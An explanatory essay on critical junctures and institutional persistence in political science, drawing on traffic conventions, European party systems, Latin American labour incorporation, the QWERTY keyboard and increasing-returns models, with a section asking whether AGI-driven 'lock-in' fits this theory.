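# Critical junctures, institutional persistence and the question of AI lock-in

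## What critical junctures and institutional persistence mean

A critical juncture is a short period in which choices have unusually large and lasting effects on an institution. An institution is a lasting set of rules or organised practices that shapes what people and groups do, such as a constitution, a party system or a pension scheme. Political scientists have used the idea of critical junctures since the 1960s to explain why similar countries came to have different institutions, and why those institutions outlasted the conflicts that produced them. Some writers on artificial intelligence have recently argued that advanced AI could fix institutions or values in place for very long periods. It is an open question whether they are describing another critical juncture or something the older theory does not cover.

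### The rule of the road

Driving on the right is a small example of a rule that outlived its cause. In the popular account, given in WorldStandards' online reference page *Why do some countries drive on the left*, French aristocrats before the Revolution travelled on the left of the road and forced peasants to the right. After 1789 the aristocrats moved to the right as well, to avoid attention. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the practice to the Low Countries, Switzerland, Germany, Poland and many parts of Spain and Italy. According to the same page, states that resisted Napoleon, including Britain and Portugal, kept left. The aristocrats' reason for keeping right no longer applies, but Parisians still keep right, as does about two thirds of the world's population.

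In this story the keep-right rule is the institution, and the revolutionary and Napoleonic years are the critical juncture. The legacy, meaning the lasting outcome that scholars attribute to a critical juncture, is that Europe stayed divided between driving on the left and driving on the right for more than a century. Once the Revolution was over, something else must have kept the rule in place, and that is called a mechanism of reproduction. Contingency is the degree to which the outcome could have been different given the conditions beforehand. It looks high here. *On The Right Side of the Road* (Weingroff, 2023), a history for the US Federal Highway Administration, quotes the road historian M. G. Lay's conclusion that there are "no technical reasons" for preferring either side.

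A good deal of the French story may be untrue. By 1999, scholars had looked for documents behind the Napoleon part and found none. Edward Planta wrote in 1827 that Paris coachmen had no established rule and jostled past one another. Russia's Empress Elizabeth had ordered traffic to the right in 1752, and Denmark made the same rule compulsory in 1793, so some of Europe adopted right-hand driving without a French army. WorldStandards' most striking evidence is Austria, where the line between the left-driving and right-driving halves matched the area affected by Napoleon's conquests of 1805. But the same page dates the western provinces' move to the right to between 1921 and 1935, more than a century after the conquests that supposedly caused it.

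The American record is better. Weingroff reports that Albert Rose, for many years the unofficial historian of the US Bureau of Public Roads, concluded that travellers in colonial America mostly kept right from the earliest settlements. Heavy freight wagons strengthened the habit from about 1750. The driver rode the left rear horse or walked on the left side of the team, with his right hand free for the whip, so he wanted oncoming wagons to pass on his left, where he could watch the gap. Pennsylvania wrote a keep-right rule into the charter of the Lancaster to Philadelphia turnpike in 1792, and New York applied one to all public highways in 1804. By the Civil War drivers in every state kept right, and the rule stayed in place after the wagons went out of use.

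If Rose was right, though, the law of 1792 changed very little, because the wagons and an older custom had already made driving on the right normal. Such circumstances are antecedent conditions, the state of affairs before a juncture, and they may explain part of what follows. WorldStandards gives a rival account in which the colonists drove on the left, as the English did, and changed sides after independence to cast off their British past. On that account, the law was part of a real turning point. How critical a juncture was therefore depends on what things were like before it.

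Scholars also disagree about the definition. In 1991 Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier, who compared eight Latin American countries, defined a critical juncture as a period of significant change that typically takes distinct forms in different countries and is hypothesised to produce distinct legacies. In 2007 Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, instead defined it as a relatively short time when the economic, cultural, ideological and organisational influences on political action relax. Powerful people then have more plausible options than usual, and their decisions can have much larger consequences. The Colliers' definition requires change, whereas Capoccia and Kelemen's allows for a near miss, in which an open period ends with the old arrangement restored. Britain's transport ministry considered moving traffic to the right in the late 1960s and rejected the idea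 as unsafe and too costly. Whether that was a near miss depends on how open the question was, and with a cost in the billions of pounds it was probably not very open.

### What keeps a rule going

Drivers keep to their side of the road mainly because other drivers do and they would have an accident if they didn't, not because they fear the police. In the standard account of such conventions, *The Economics of Convention*, the economist H. Peyton Young (1996) defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing". Each person conforms because everyone else does. Other rules need more support. In *Social Norms*, Young (2007) adds that people may punish those who break a norm, such as by jumping a queue, or may come to feel that breaking it is wrong, so that they carry their litter home even when nobody is watching.

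In Young's model of how norms change, a single process produces both persistence and sudden change. Each period, members of a large population meet in random pairs and choose between two options, say left and right. Both members of a pair do better if their choices match. A person reconsiders with probability λ and otherwise repeats their last choice. Someone who reconsiders nearly always picks the best reply to what the population did in the previous period, but with a small probability ε picks at random. If everyone has been choosing right, a few random choices of left don't change the norm, because right is still the best reply and the people who strayed go back to it. But if enough people happen to choose left at the same time, left becomes the best reply and the whole population quickly switches.

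The result is long periods of stability with rapid shifts in between. Separate societies can also settle on different answers to the same problem. By 1919, 104 of the world's territories drove on the left and 104 on the right. Only random choice disrupts a convention in this model, so if ε were zero, a population that drove on the right would do so forever.

Institutions may persist through habit as well as calculation. In *The Complex Evolution of a Simple Traffic Convention*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2003) simulated 40 drivers on a two-lane ring, half going each way. Each driver looked ten zones ahead, took account of where the others were, and chose a lane. A collision killed both drivers, and two new ones replaced them. Each driver also had a habit, represented by a running score that rose with every move on the left and fell with every move on the right. These changes shrank as the moves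 added up, so early moves counted most. The drivers did not always settle on a shared side. Habit often helped them reach one or keep it, though in some circumstances it was disruptive. A simulation of 40 drivers with two options is weak evidence about constitutions, but it shows how a mechanism of reproduction could work by changing people's inclinations as well as their incentives.

### Path dependence, broad and narrow

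Writers use "path dependence" in a weaker and a stronger sense. The weaker sense is that earlier events affect later ones, which is true of almost everything. The stronger sense is that each step along a path makes it harder to leave. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, gave political scientists the stronger sense by grounding path dependence in increasing returns, a process in which an option becomes more beneficial relative to its alternatives the longer or more widely people use it.

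The political scientist Margaret Levi argued in 1997 that "path dependence" should imply that a course is hard to reverse if the term is to mean anything. She suggested picturing a tree instead of a path. Many branches grow from one trunk, and a climber tends to follow the branch on which she began, though she can turn back or clamber across to another, and must do so if her branch dies. Capoccia and Kelemen trace an earlier version of the tree image to Sidney Verba, who used it in 1971 to show how choices at critical moments set off long sequences of development. Levi's version also shows the difficulty of turning back.

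Switching the side of the road people drive on gets harder as time passes and the number of cars grows, according to National Geographic's *The Right (and Left) Stuff* (2013). London's streets, for example, suit traffic on the left. Switching sides is even more expensive for railways, which is the main reason trains in Argentina and Belgium keep left while cars keep right.

Path dependence in the narrow sense makes an institution hard to leave, but countries have still changed the side of the road they drive on. Thirty-four territories moved from left to right between 1919 and 1986. In Sweden, 82.9% of voters rejected the move in a 1955 referendum, but parliament passed a law for it in 1963 and the country switched on 3 September 1967. By then all of Sweden's neighbours drove on the right, and about 90% of Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, which suits right-hand traffic.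 The need to coordinate with each other had kept Swedes on the left, but the need to coordinate with neighbouring countries now favoured the right. Samoa moved from right to left in 2009 so that people could import cheaper cars from Australia, New Zealand and Japan, although 14,000 of its 18,000 vehicles suited driving on the right.

### History against function

Historical institutionalism is the school of political science that explains institutions by the timing and order of past events. The name came into use around 1990, but its view of history is older. Karl Polanyi, writing in 1944 about the rise of the market economy, distinguished "critical periods" from the "connecting stretches of time" between them.

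Explanations based on critical junctures usually compete with functional explanations, which hold that an institution exists because of the benefit it now provides. Function explains why every country with traffic has a rule about which side of the road to drive on, since each needs one to prevent collisions. It cannot explain why France drives on the right and Britain on the left, because both rules prevent collisions equally well. Explaining that difference requires tracing the sequence of events in each country. The United Nations Security Council is a more important example. France has a permanent seat because of its standing at the end of the Second World War, and people designing the council from scratch some decades later would probably not have given it one.

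Young's analysis of money gives a reason to doubt the functionalist reply that harmful institutions get weeded out, leaving mostly those that work. Suppose two goods could serve as money, and each is useful for exchange only if the other party uses it too, but has value as ornament regardless. To take invented numbers, let tokens be worth 10 as money and 1 as ornament, and beads 4 as money and 5 as ornament. A society that uses tokens is better off, with 11 per person against 9. But people who think the other party equally likely to use either good will expect 6 from tokens and 7 from beads. Young shows that imitation and occasional error tend in the long run to lead a society to the safer choice, here beads. He allows that societies with better norms may displace the others, or that the others may copy them, so weeding out can happen, but it is slow and not guaranteed.

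### Two meanings of lock-in

In economics, lock-in is a self-reinforcing process of settling on one option. W. Brian Arthur used the word in the title of a 1989 article on competing technologies, and political scientists adopted it from there, along with the idea of increasing returns. In writing on artificial general intelligence (AGI), lock-in means a sharp and lasting fall in uncertainty about an important feature of the long-run future. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. A system that outdid every programmer but still needed people to run a hospital ward would not qualify.

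Either kind of lock-in can occur without the other, because the economic term refers to a mechanism, in which use makes an option more attractive, while the AGI term refers to how long a result lasts, whatever produced it. Britain is locked into driving on the left in the economic sense, but it is quite uncertain which side its drivers will use in a thousand years. An asteroid that killed everybody would settle much about the long-run future without any option having become more attractive through use.

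People who expect lock-in from AGI could therefore be making a fairly modest claim or a radical one. The modest claim is that AI will bring another short period of consequential choices, as wars and revolutions have done, and that the results will last about as long as institutions usually do. The radical claim is that the results would not decay as past institutions have, because AI could remove the causes of decay.

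The difference shows up in the hazard rate, the chance that an institution ends in a given year, given that it has lasted until then. If an institution has a constant hazard of 2% a year, its chance of surviving t years is 0.98 to the power t, or about a half after 34 years, 13% after a century and roughly 4 in 100,000 after five centuries. A new critical juncture might replace it with something much better or much worse, but if the hazard stays at 2%, the replacement will almost certainly end within five centuries too. If the hazard instead halves every hundred years, the chance of surviving the first century is still 13%, but the chance of never ending rises from zero to nearly 2%. With a constant hazard of one in 10,000 a year, 95% of institutions would survive five centuries.

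If the modest claim is right, records of how long constitutions, regimes and parties have lasted are a fair guide to how long the results of an AI juncture would last. If the radical claim is right, they may not be, just as life tables would be a poor guide to how long people would live if they stopped ageing. Both claims could be true if AI first opened institutions to change and then preserved whatever resulted. The radical claim could also be true without the modest one, if institutions gradually became less likely to end, with no short period of open choice. The two claims need different evidence. To support the modest claim, it is enough to show that old constraints are loosening and that people in power have real alternatives. To support the radical claim, one must explain what ended institutions in the past and why each of those causes would stop operating.

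## 1967 to 1991: from frozen party systems to Collier and Collier's eight countries

In the mid-1960s most voters in Western Europe were still choosing among parties that had competed for their parents' votes in the 1920s. The American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset and the Norwegian political scientist Stein Rokkan tried to explain this in a 1967 essay, *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments*. *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research* (Collier and Munck 2022) dates the comparative study of critical junctures to this essay and traces the underlying idea to Max Weber. Weber wrote of historical "switchmen" who, like railway workers, select the tracks along which later action runs.

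### How Europe's party systems froze

Lipset and Rokkan started from four cleavages, the lasting social divisions around which parties organise, and linked each to a critical juncture. The Reformation and Counter-Reformation of the 16th and 17th centuries set the centres of emerging nations against their peripheries, in disputes over whether religion and language should be national. The French Revolution and the nation-building that followed it set state against church, above all over who would run the schools. The Industrial Revolution set landowners against industrialists over tariffs. It also set workers against owners, but Lipset and Rokkan placed that cleavage's juncture in 1917, when the Russian Revolution made workers' parties choose between national politics and international revolution.

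The alliances that leaders made in one of these conflicts limited their options in the next. In the Nordic countries the state had taken over the church during the Reformation, so governments in the 19th century seldom faced a powerful church defending its schools, and no large Catholic party formed. In Belgium and the Netherlands the churches fought the government over schooling, and their campaigns grew into mass parties. Scandinavian farmers formed parties against the towns, while British landowners and industrialists eventually united in the Conservative Party. Socialist parties then appeared nearly everywhere. Lipset and Rokkan concluded that the older conflicts accounted for most of the differences between party systems, and that the conflict between workers and owners had made them more alike.

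They also argued that these systems had "frozen" by the 1920s. By then most European countries had given all men the vote, and many had given it to women. The existing parties had already recruited the new voters, often through trade unions, churches, newspapers and clubs, so a new party had few unattached voters to appeal to. Some older parties had also protected themselves by introducing proportional representation, which let them keep seats as the socialists grew.

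Collier and Munck fairly call the idea of freezing "somewhat vague". Lipset and Rokkan gave reasons why new parties struggled in the 1920s, but these do not fully explain why people born in the 1930s voted as their parents had. The freeze also ended. In Denmark's 1973 election the number of parties in parliament rose from five to ten, and in 1994 Italy's Christian Democrats, who had been in every government since the war, broke up.

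### Causes that act once and causes that keep acting

Arthur Stinchcombe, another American sociologist, gave a more exact account of persistence in *Constructing Social Theories* (1968) by distinguishing historical causes from constant causes. A historical cause acts at one time, and its effect then helps to sustain itself. A constant cause produces the same outcome year after year only because it keeps acting.

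Suppose a Catholic party wins a third of the vote for fifty years. If it does so because bishops tell their congregations how to vote before every election, the cause is constant, and the party would lose votes soon after the bishops stopped. The cause is historical if an old dispute over schools left the party with its own unions, newspapers and youth clubs, which teach each new generation to vote for it. The party could then keep its share of the vote long after everyone had forgotten the dispute.

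A simple equation shows the difference. Let y be the party's strength in a given year and x the outside pressure in its favour:

y(t+1) = b × y(t) + a × x(t)

If b is zero, the party's strength depends entirely on this year's pressure, and x is a constant cause. If b is above zero, some of its strength carries over by itself. With b at 0.95 and no further pressure, about half of the original strength remains after 14 years and 8% after fifty. For the effect to last forever, b would have to equal 1 and no outside pressure could ever oppose it.

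The party's election results may look equally steady in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a researcher needs a time when the outside pressure weakened, or two places where it differed. Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, therefore treat a constant cause as a rival to any explanation based on a critical juncture. They also credit Stinchcombe with adding "sunk costs" to the vocabulary for causes that reproduce themselves. Sunk costs are the money, time and training people have already put into an arrangement and would waste by abandoning it.

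In the 1980s the political scientist Stephen Krasner borrowed the idea of punctuated equilibrium from biology. The palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould had used the term in 1972 for their argument that species stay much the same for most of their existence and change in short bursts. Krasner thought states and their institutions also changed rapidly during crises and then stayed stable for long periods. He added that the reasons people create an institution may differ from the reasons it survives.

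The analogy has limits. Eldredge and Gould explained the bursts by proposing that new species usually arose in small populations cut off from the rest. Krasner's states have no obvious equivalent to this mechanism. Punctuated equilibrium describes a pattern that a historian might find, but the historian still has to explain both the bursts and the calm between them.

### Bringing labour into politics

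Collier and Collier, in *Shaping the political arena* (1991), brought these ideas together in a study of Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru, Uruguay and Venezuela. Their definition of a critical juncture treats the legacy as a hypothesis, so a researcher who proposes a juncture must show that a legacy followed and rule out other causes. David Collier later reworked the framework into a five-step template.

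Collier and Collier studied the arrival of organised workers in national politics. In the early 20th century, workers in Latin America's cities, ports, mines and oilfields formed unions, many of which became radical. Several countries had strikes that came close to insurrection. Politicians debated the "social question" of how to accommodate this new group. Governments eventually moved from mainly repressing unions to legalising and regulating them.

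Collier and Collier call this step labour incorporation. They date it from the first sustained and at least partly successful attempt by a state to support and shape an institutionalised labour movement. Incorporation included legal status for unions, a system for handling industrial disputes, and new relations between unions and parties. It did not necessarily make workers more powerful, because a government could legalise unions in order to control them.

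The authors sorted the eight countries into four types, with two countries in each.

| Type of incorporation | Countries and dates | What leaders did | Later party system |
|---|---|---|---|
| State incorporation | Chile 1920–31, Brazil 1930–45 | Governments legalised unions but controlled them and kept them out of party politics | Many parties, pulling towards the extremes |
| Radical populism | Mexico 1917–40, Venezuela 1935–48 | New reforming parties mobilised workers and peasants together | A broad centre that included the unions |
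| Electoral mobilisation by a traditional party | Uruguay 1903–16, Colombia 1930–45 | An old party sought workers' votes, with weaker ties to unions | Two old parties that kept winning elections amid social conflict |
| Labour populism | Peru 1939–48, Argentina 1943–55 | A populist party built close ties with unions and did much less for peasants | Stalemate over whether that party could govern |

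Incorporation periods lasted from nine years in Peru to 23 in Mexico, and began as early as 1903 and as late as 1943. With dates so far apart, no single world event could have started them all. Collier and Collier held that even the Great Depression did not contribute directly to the politics they were explaining. Uruguay's incorporation period ended before the crash of 1929, and Argentina's began 14 years after it.

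The dates also depend on judgement. Some specialists would start Argentina's incorporation in the 1930s, under conservative governments, instead of with Juan Perón. In Peru, President Augusto Leguía's government took significant steps on labour in 1919 and 1920. Collier and Collier considered both cases and decided that neither met their definition. They had to make such decisions because Uruguay in 1903 and Argentina in 1943 were very different places, and comparing them works only if the same thing happened in both.

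### One pair: Brazil and Chile

Before incorporation, landowners in Brazil and Chile controlled the rural workforce, and usually its votes, and had great influence over government. In Mexico, peasants had taken up arms in the revolution that began in 1910. Collier and Collier found that such differences in rural elites' power substantially matched the later types of incorporation. Reformers in Brazil and Chile could not easily defeat the landowners, so they compromised with them and left the countryside largely alone.

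In Chile, Arturo Alessandri won the presidency in 1920 promising labour reform, but congress blocked his bills. In September 1924 army officers put pressure on congress, which passed the laws within days. Carlos Ibáñez, an army officer who ruled as a dictator from 1927 to 1931, suppressed Communist and anarchist unions and promoted legal ones under state supervision. In Brazil, Getúlio Vargas took power in 1930 and set up a labour ministry within weeks. His government recognised only one union for each occupation in each area, and it could refuse recognition or remove a union's leaders. Neither Ibáñez nor Vargas used a mass party to win workers over while building these systems.

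Collier and Collier call the period after each dictator fell the aftermath. In Chile, the Socialists and Communists gained the loyalty of many unions, and in 1938 they helped a centrist from the Radical Party win the presidency. The alliance broke down, and in 1948 Chile banned the Communist Party. In Brazil, Vargas and his allies founded a labour party in 1945, as his dictatorship was ending, and used the official unions to build it. It competed for workers with the Communists, whom the government banned in 1947. In both countries, politicians tried to build a broad coalition of workers and the middle class only after the state had organised the unions. Collier and Collier call the result aborted populism.

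This left Brazil and Chile without a strong centre party to which most organised workers belonged. Mexican union leaders, by contrast, bargained inside the ruling party. In Brazil and Chile, much of the labour movement stood to the left of the centre parties, and politics became more polarised in the 1960s. Brazil's army overthrew João Goulart, a president from the labour party, in 1964. In Chile, the left, centre and right each had roughly a third of the vote. The socialist Salvador Allende became president in 1970 with 36.6%, and the army overthrew him in 1973.

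Incorporation explains divided party systems more convincingly than it explains coups, which had more immediate causes as well, including inflation, the Cold War and decisions by particular officers. Collier and Munck similarly suggest treating the ties between unions and parties as the core of the legacy and its effects on regimes as secondary, and they warn against calling the breakdowns of the 1960s and 1970s inevitable.

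### How a legacy forms and how it lasts

The Brazilian and Chilean story took decades to unfold, so Collier and Collier (1991) distinguish the mechanisms of production, the steps by which a legacy emerges, from the mechanisms of reproduction, which then sustain it. They draw this distinction in *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, the chapter that lays out their framework.

The legacy of incorporation often emerged through a series of reversals. In Venezuela, the party Democratic Action came to power in 1945 with a radical programme. Conservatives and military officers reacted against it, and a coup removed it in 1948. After ten years of military rule, it returned to legal politics in 1958, more moderate and bound by a pact with its rivals. The arrangement that followed this pact lasted, but a researcher writing in 1955 might easily have concluded that the legacy of incorporation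 was dictatorship.

Brazil's union tax shows how reproduction can work. From the early 1940s every worker in a formal job paid a day's wages a year to the official union system, whether or not they had joined a union. This gave union leaders a steady income as long as the state recognised them, so they had little reason to recruit members, and the unions stayed weak. With few members, the unions could not have funded themselves from voluntary dues, so their leaders had good reason to defend the tax.

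This continued without anyone needing to repeat Vargas's original bargain, which makes the tax a good example of what Stinchcombe meant by a historical cause. Collier and Munck observe that scholars have worked out the mechanisms that reproduce a legacy more fully than those that produce it. The gap matters because the fact that leaders made important choices during a juncture does not by itself explain which of the later reactions lasted.

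A legacy can also be stable without being peaceful. For nearly two decades after the army removed Perón in 1955, Argentine governments fell often, and for much the same reason. Perón's followers remained the largest group of voters, but the army would not let them govern. Other parties could hardly win without Peronist votes, and the army was likely to overthrow anyone who allowed Peronists to win. The Argentine political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell called this an "impossible game". Arturo Frondizi became president in 1958 with Perón's support and let Peronists stand in provincial elections in 1962. They won several provinces, and the army deposed him.

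Measuring persistence by how long governments or regimes last is misleading in Argentina's case, because its political arrangements were short-lived but the conflict behind them hardly changed. The case could also make the idea of a legacy too easy to apply, since a determined researcher can find some continuity in almost any disorder. O'Donnell's account avoids this by specifying the players, their options and the move that would lead the army to intervene.

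### What eight countries can show

The pairs are the strongest part of the design. Argentina was much richer and more urban than Peru, Uruguay than Colombia, and Chile than Brazil. Yet each richer country's party system resembled that of the poorer country in its pair, which had brought labour into politics in a similar way. If level of development had determined party systems, the richer countries should have resembled one another instead.

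The match between type of incorporation and later party system is weaker evidence than it would be if the countries had been sorted independently on each, because Collier and Collier knew both halves of each country's history when they devised the categories in *Shaping the political arena*. There are 105 ways to sort eight countries into four pairs, so two scholars who each sorted them without knowing the other's criterion or results would agree completely by chance less than 1% of the time. The actual match is much weaker evidence than that figure suggests. The pairs also match less well on regimes. Uruguay and Colombia are a pair, but Uruguay had a coup in 1973, while Colombia kept its elected government.

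Antecedent conditions are a further difficulty. If strong landowners led to state incorporation in Brazil and Chile, they might also have divided the party systems directly, whatever Vargas and Ibáñez had done. Eight cases are too few to hold the power of landowners constant while varying the type of incorporation. The detailed histories help by showing specific links, such as the late founding of Brazil's labour party, but it is harder to show what would have happened without those links.

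Constant causes are a more direct alternative to the legacy as an explanation. Collier and Collier attribute the frequency and militancy of strikes partly to incorporation. But miners and oil workers who lived in isolated settlements that produced for export commonly struck often. If a country had many such settlements in both 1920 and 1960, its workers might have struck often in both years because of where they lived and worked. Collier and Collier treat this as a rival explanation that may account for part of the pattern in some countries.

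Countries without large mining settlements provide a useful check. Argentina exported mainly meat and grain, yet its unions were among the most militant in the region, and isolated mines cannot explain that militancy. Chile is harder to judge because it had both isolated mines and a labour movement tied to parties of the left. Each could have encouraged strikes, and the mines may also have helped the left win over the unions.

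### How the legacies ended

Collier and Collier's framework includes the end of the legacy, which they hold must come at some point. The sociologist Stanley Lieberson, whose argument Collier and Munck relay, gives one reason to expect this. A legacy that reproduces itself must do so repeatedly, so even a small chance of failure at each step adds up, as it does with a constant hazard rate.

Armies ended several of the political systems that had grown out of incorporation, with coups in Brazil in 1964, Argentina in 1966, Peru in 1968, and Chile and Uruguay in 1973. The coups came 11 years after incorporation ended in Argentina, about 20 years after in Brazil and Peru, 42 in Chile and 57 in Uruguay. Collier and Collier argue that the legacy of incorporation was itself partly responsible for these coups.

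Party loyalties often outlived the regimes. Argentina's Peronists won the presidency again in 1973 and 1989. Uruguay's two old parties took first and second place when elections returned in 1984, and no third party won the presidency until 2004. In Brazil, by contrast, the military government abolished the existing parties in 1965, and the party system after military rule was largely new.

The three countries without coups kept their arrangements longer. Mexico's ruling party lost the presidency in 2000, 60 years after incorporation ended. Venezuela's old parties lost control with Hugo Chávez's election in 1998, and in 2002 Colombians elected a president who had run outside the two traditional parties. These changes followed economic reforms rather than military intervention. After the debt crisis of the 1980s, governments across the region cut tariffs, sold state firms and reduced job protections,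 which removed many of the benefits that had held unions and parties together. In Argentina, Mexico and Venezuela, presidents from the parties that had incorporated labour carried out much of this programme.

Kenneth Roberts, a political scientist who studies Latin American parties, argues that these market reforms were a new critical juncture. If he is right, a later juncture did much to end the legacies of an earlier one. But some parts of those legacies lasted longer than others. Brazil's union tax survived the coup of 1964, the return of civilian rule in 1985 and the market reforms of the 1990s, and workers had to pay it until congress made it voluntary in 2017.

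## 1985 to 2000: Pierson brings increasing returns into politics

Brazil's union leaders defended the union tax because they lived on it. By the 1980s, political scientists had many such explanations of particular institutions in particular countries, but no general account of why an institution might become harder to leave as it aged. Pierson later found the beginnings of one in economists' work on increasing returns, where the best-known example was the QWERTY keyboard.

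### The typewriter keyboard

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) asked why the top row of letters on a computer keyboard begins with QWERTY when nothing about a computer requires it. He traced the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal arms that carried the machine's letters jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams, and the gun maker Remington finished the layout in 1873.

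At the start of the 1880s, the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Rival designs were appearing, some with no typebars to jam. Several used the Ideal layout, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

David attributed this to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which people learned on Remington's layout from the start. An office got more out of a machine if it could hire typists who knew its layout, and typists got more out of knowing a layout that many offices used. As QWERTY spread, it therefore became cheaper to use relative to other layouts. Because rearranging keys was easy and retraining typists was hard, manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David concluded that the industry had standardised too early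 on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which switching to a layout patented by August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey in 1932 repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

### Two kinds of urn

David compared typists choosing a keyboard layout one after another to someone drawing balls from an urn. The simplest version, the Pólya urn, starts with one red ball and one black. A person draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats.

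After two draws the urn holds four balls. The chance that both draws were red is 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. The chance that both were black is the same, which leaves one third for one of each. After any number of draws, every possible number of red balls is equally likely, so red's share may settle anywhere between 0 and 100%.

Early luck soon narrows the range. If red has a share p of the N balls now in the urn, its final share has a mean of p and a standard deviation of

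√( p(1 − p) / (N + 1) )

With 8 red balls out of 10, red's final share has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.12, so red could still finish well below or above its present share. With 80 out of 100, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is only about 0.04.

If 8 of the 10 balls are red, red's expected share after the next draw is still exactly 0.8, so its share does not tend to grow. The share settles because each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total. The first draw moves red's share up or down by 17 percentage points, but a draw from an urn of 100 balls with 80 red moves it by less than one point.

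In other urns, one colour takes over. Suppose the chance of adding a red ball is p² / (p² + (1 − p)²) instead of p. When red has 60% of the balls, the chance that the next addition is red is 69%. At 80% it is 94%, and at 95% it is 99.7%. The leading colour's chance of being added is now larger than its share, so its share tends to grow until it has practically the whole urn. David relied on a theorem by Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski that one colour's share goes to 100% when increasing returns have no upper limit. Their 1987 paper, *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, covers a wide class of urns in which the chance of each addition is a non-linear function of the current shares.

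Both urns are unpredictable at first and rigid later, but they represent different kinds of stability. Western Europe's party systems, in which several parties kept fairly steady shares for decades, look more like the Polya urn. The rule of the road looks like the urn that tips, since if 80% of a country's drivers keep right, the rest will soon do the same.

### Arthur's model of lock-in

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, showed how ordinary self-interested choices could produce tipping. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each makes a permanent choice between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a buyer's preferred technology is worth 10 and the other 6, and that each earlier buyer of a technology adds 1 to its value for everyone.

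At first all the buyers follow their own taste, so the gap between A and B changes at random, as if each sale were a coin toss. Once A is five sales ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A. Everyone then chooses A, and its lead grows with each sale. With these numbers, one technology captures the market after 25 sales on average.

Arthur pointed out that the winner of such a process is unpredictable, even for an observer who knows every buyer's tastes and the value of each technology. Early accidents do not average out the way they would if returns were constant or falling. The result also becomes harder to change as sales accumulate. When A is five sales ahead, a subsidy of just over 1 would bring back the buyers who prefer B. After another hundred sales, the subsidy would have to be just over 101.

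The fourth property is that the result may be inefficient. Suppose all buyers have the same tastes. A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 with each sale of A, while B is worth 8 and would gain 3 with each sale of B. The first buyer chooses A, and so does every later buyer, because A is always worth more at the time of the choice. The thirtieth buyer gets 39 from A but would have got 95 from B if everyone had chosen B from the start.

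Arthur used "historical small events" to mean events outside the observer's knowledge, such as the order in which buyers arrive. An observer who knew the order could predict which technology would win. Contingency in this sense depends partly on what the observer knows, so a historian who calls an outcome contingent should say which facts she is holding fixed. Lock-in also requires returns to keep rising for long enough. Arthur noted that if the gains from use run out, two technologies can share a market indefinitely.

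Economists took some time to accept the argument. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, four leading journals rejected the paper over six years. It appeared as Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

### From technologies to institutions

Arthur identified four conditions that produce increasing returns. The economic historian Douglass North argued in *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990) that all four apply to institutions too. A state pension scheme can illustrate this.

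| Source of increasing returns | In a technology | In a state pension scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Large set-up costs | A factory spreads its fixed costs over more units | Creating the agency and its records costs far more than enrolling one more worker |
| Learning effects | Engineers improve a design as people use it | Officials, employers and lawyers become expert in the rules |
| Coordination effects | More cars bring more filling stations, which attract more drivers | Firms and insurers design private pensions to fit around the state one |
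| Adaptive expectations | Buyers choose the product they expect to win | Workers save less because they expect the scheme to pay |

North thought the effect was strongest in whole sets of institutions that fit together, which he called an institutional matrix. People learn the skills the matrix rewards. If it rewards piracy, he observed, they will invest in becoming good pirates, and will then have little interest in laws that protect merchants.

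North used this to explain why poor countries had not copied the institutions of rich ones and caught up. Persistent poverty is not strong evidence for the theory by itself, because constant causes such as disease or distance from markets could also keep a country poor. But North's argument did extend increasing returns from technology to institutions. As Pierson points out, Arthur's four conditions concern how people behave around a technology rather than the technology itself.

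### Four features of politics

Pierson's own contribution was to ask how politics differs from markets. He began with public goods, such as national defence, which people enjoy whether or not they pay and which cost little to extend to one more person. Markets supply too few of these goods, so governments use compulsion to provide them. He argued that four features of politics follow from or accompany this, and that each encourages positive feedback.

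One source of increasing returns in politics is the need for collective action. A worker with an unpleasant boss can look for another job alone, but a voter who wants a new party needs many thousands of people to want it too, and to believe that the others will turn up. The founders have to pay for offices and organisers long before members' dues can cover them. Coming second may also be worth very little, as it was for the Mensheviks in 1917. Once a party has overcome these difficulties, the expectation that others will turn up helps it keep its support. This supplies part of the mechanism missing from Lipset and Rokkan's account of frozen party systems.

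Pierson's main evidence here comes from the political scientist Theda Skocpol. She counted 58 voluntary associations since the 1830s that had ever enrolled more than 1% of the American population, or 0.5% for groups open to only one sex. At the end of the 1990s, 26 were still above the threshold, and 16 of these had reached it by the 1940s. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 had stayed above it for at least five decades and ten were still above it.

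These organisations lasted a long time given that people could leave them at will, but they are a poor guide to ordinary associations, because Skocpol counted only those that had at some time become enormous. The figures also don't show that the groups became more secure with age. About half of the older groups stayed above the threshold for fifty years, and a quarter were above it a century or more after their founding. A constant chance of about 1.4% a year of falling below the threshold would produce much the same figures. The comparison is rough, because the fifty years are counted from when a group reached the threshold and the century from when it was founded. Still, if increasing returns were making the groups harder to displace, their yearly chance of falling below the threshold should have declined over time.

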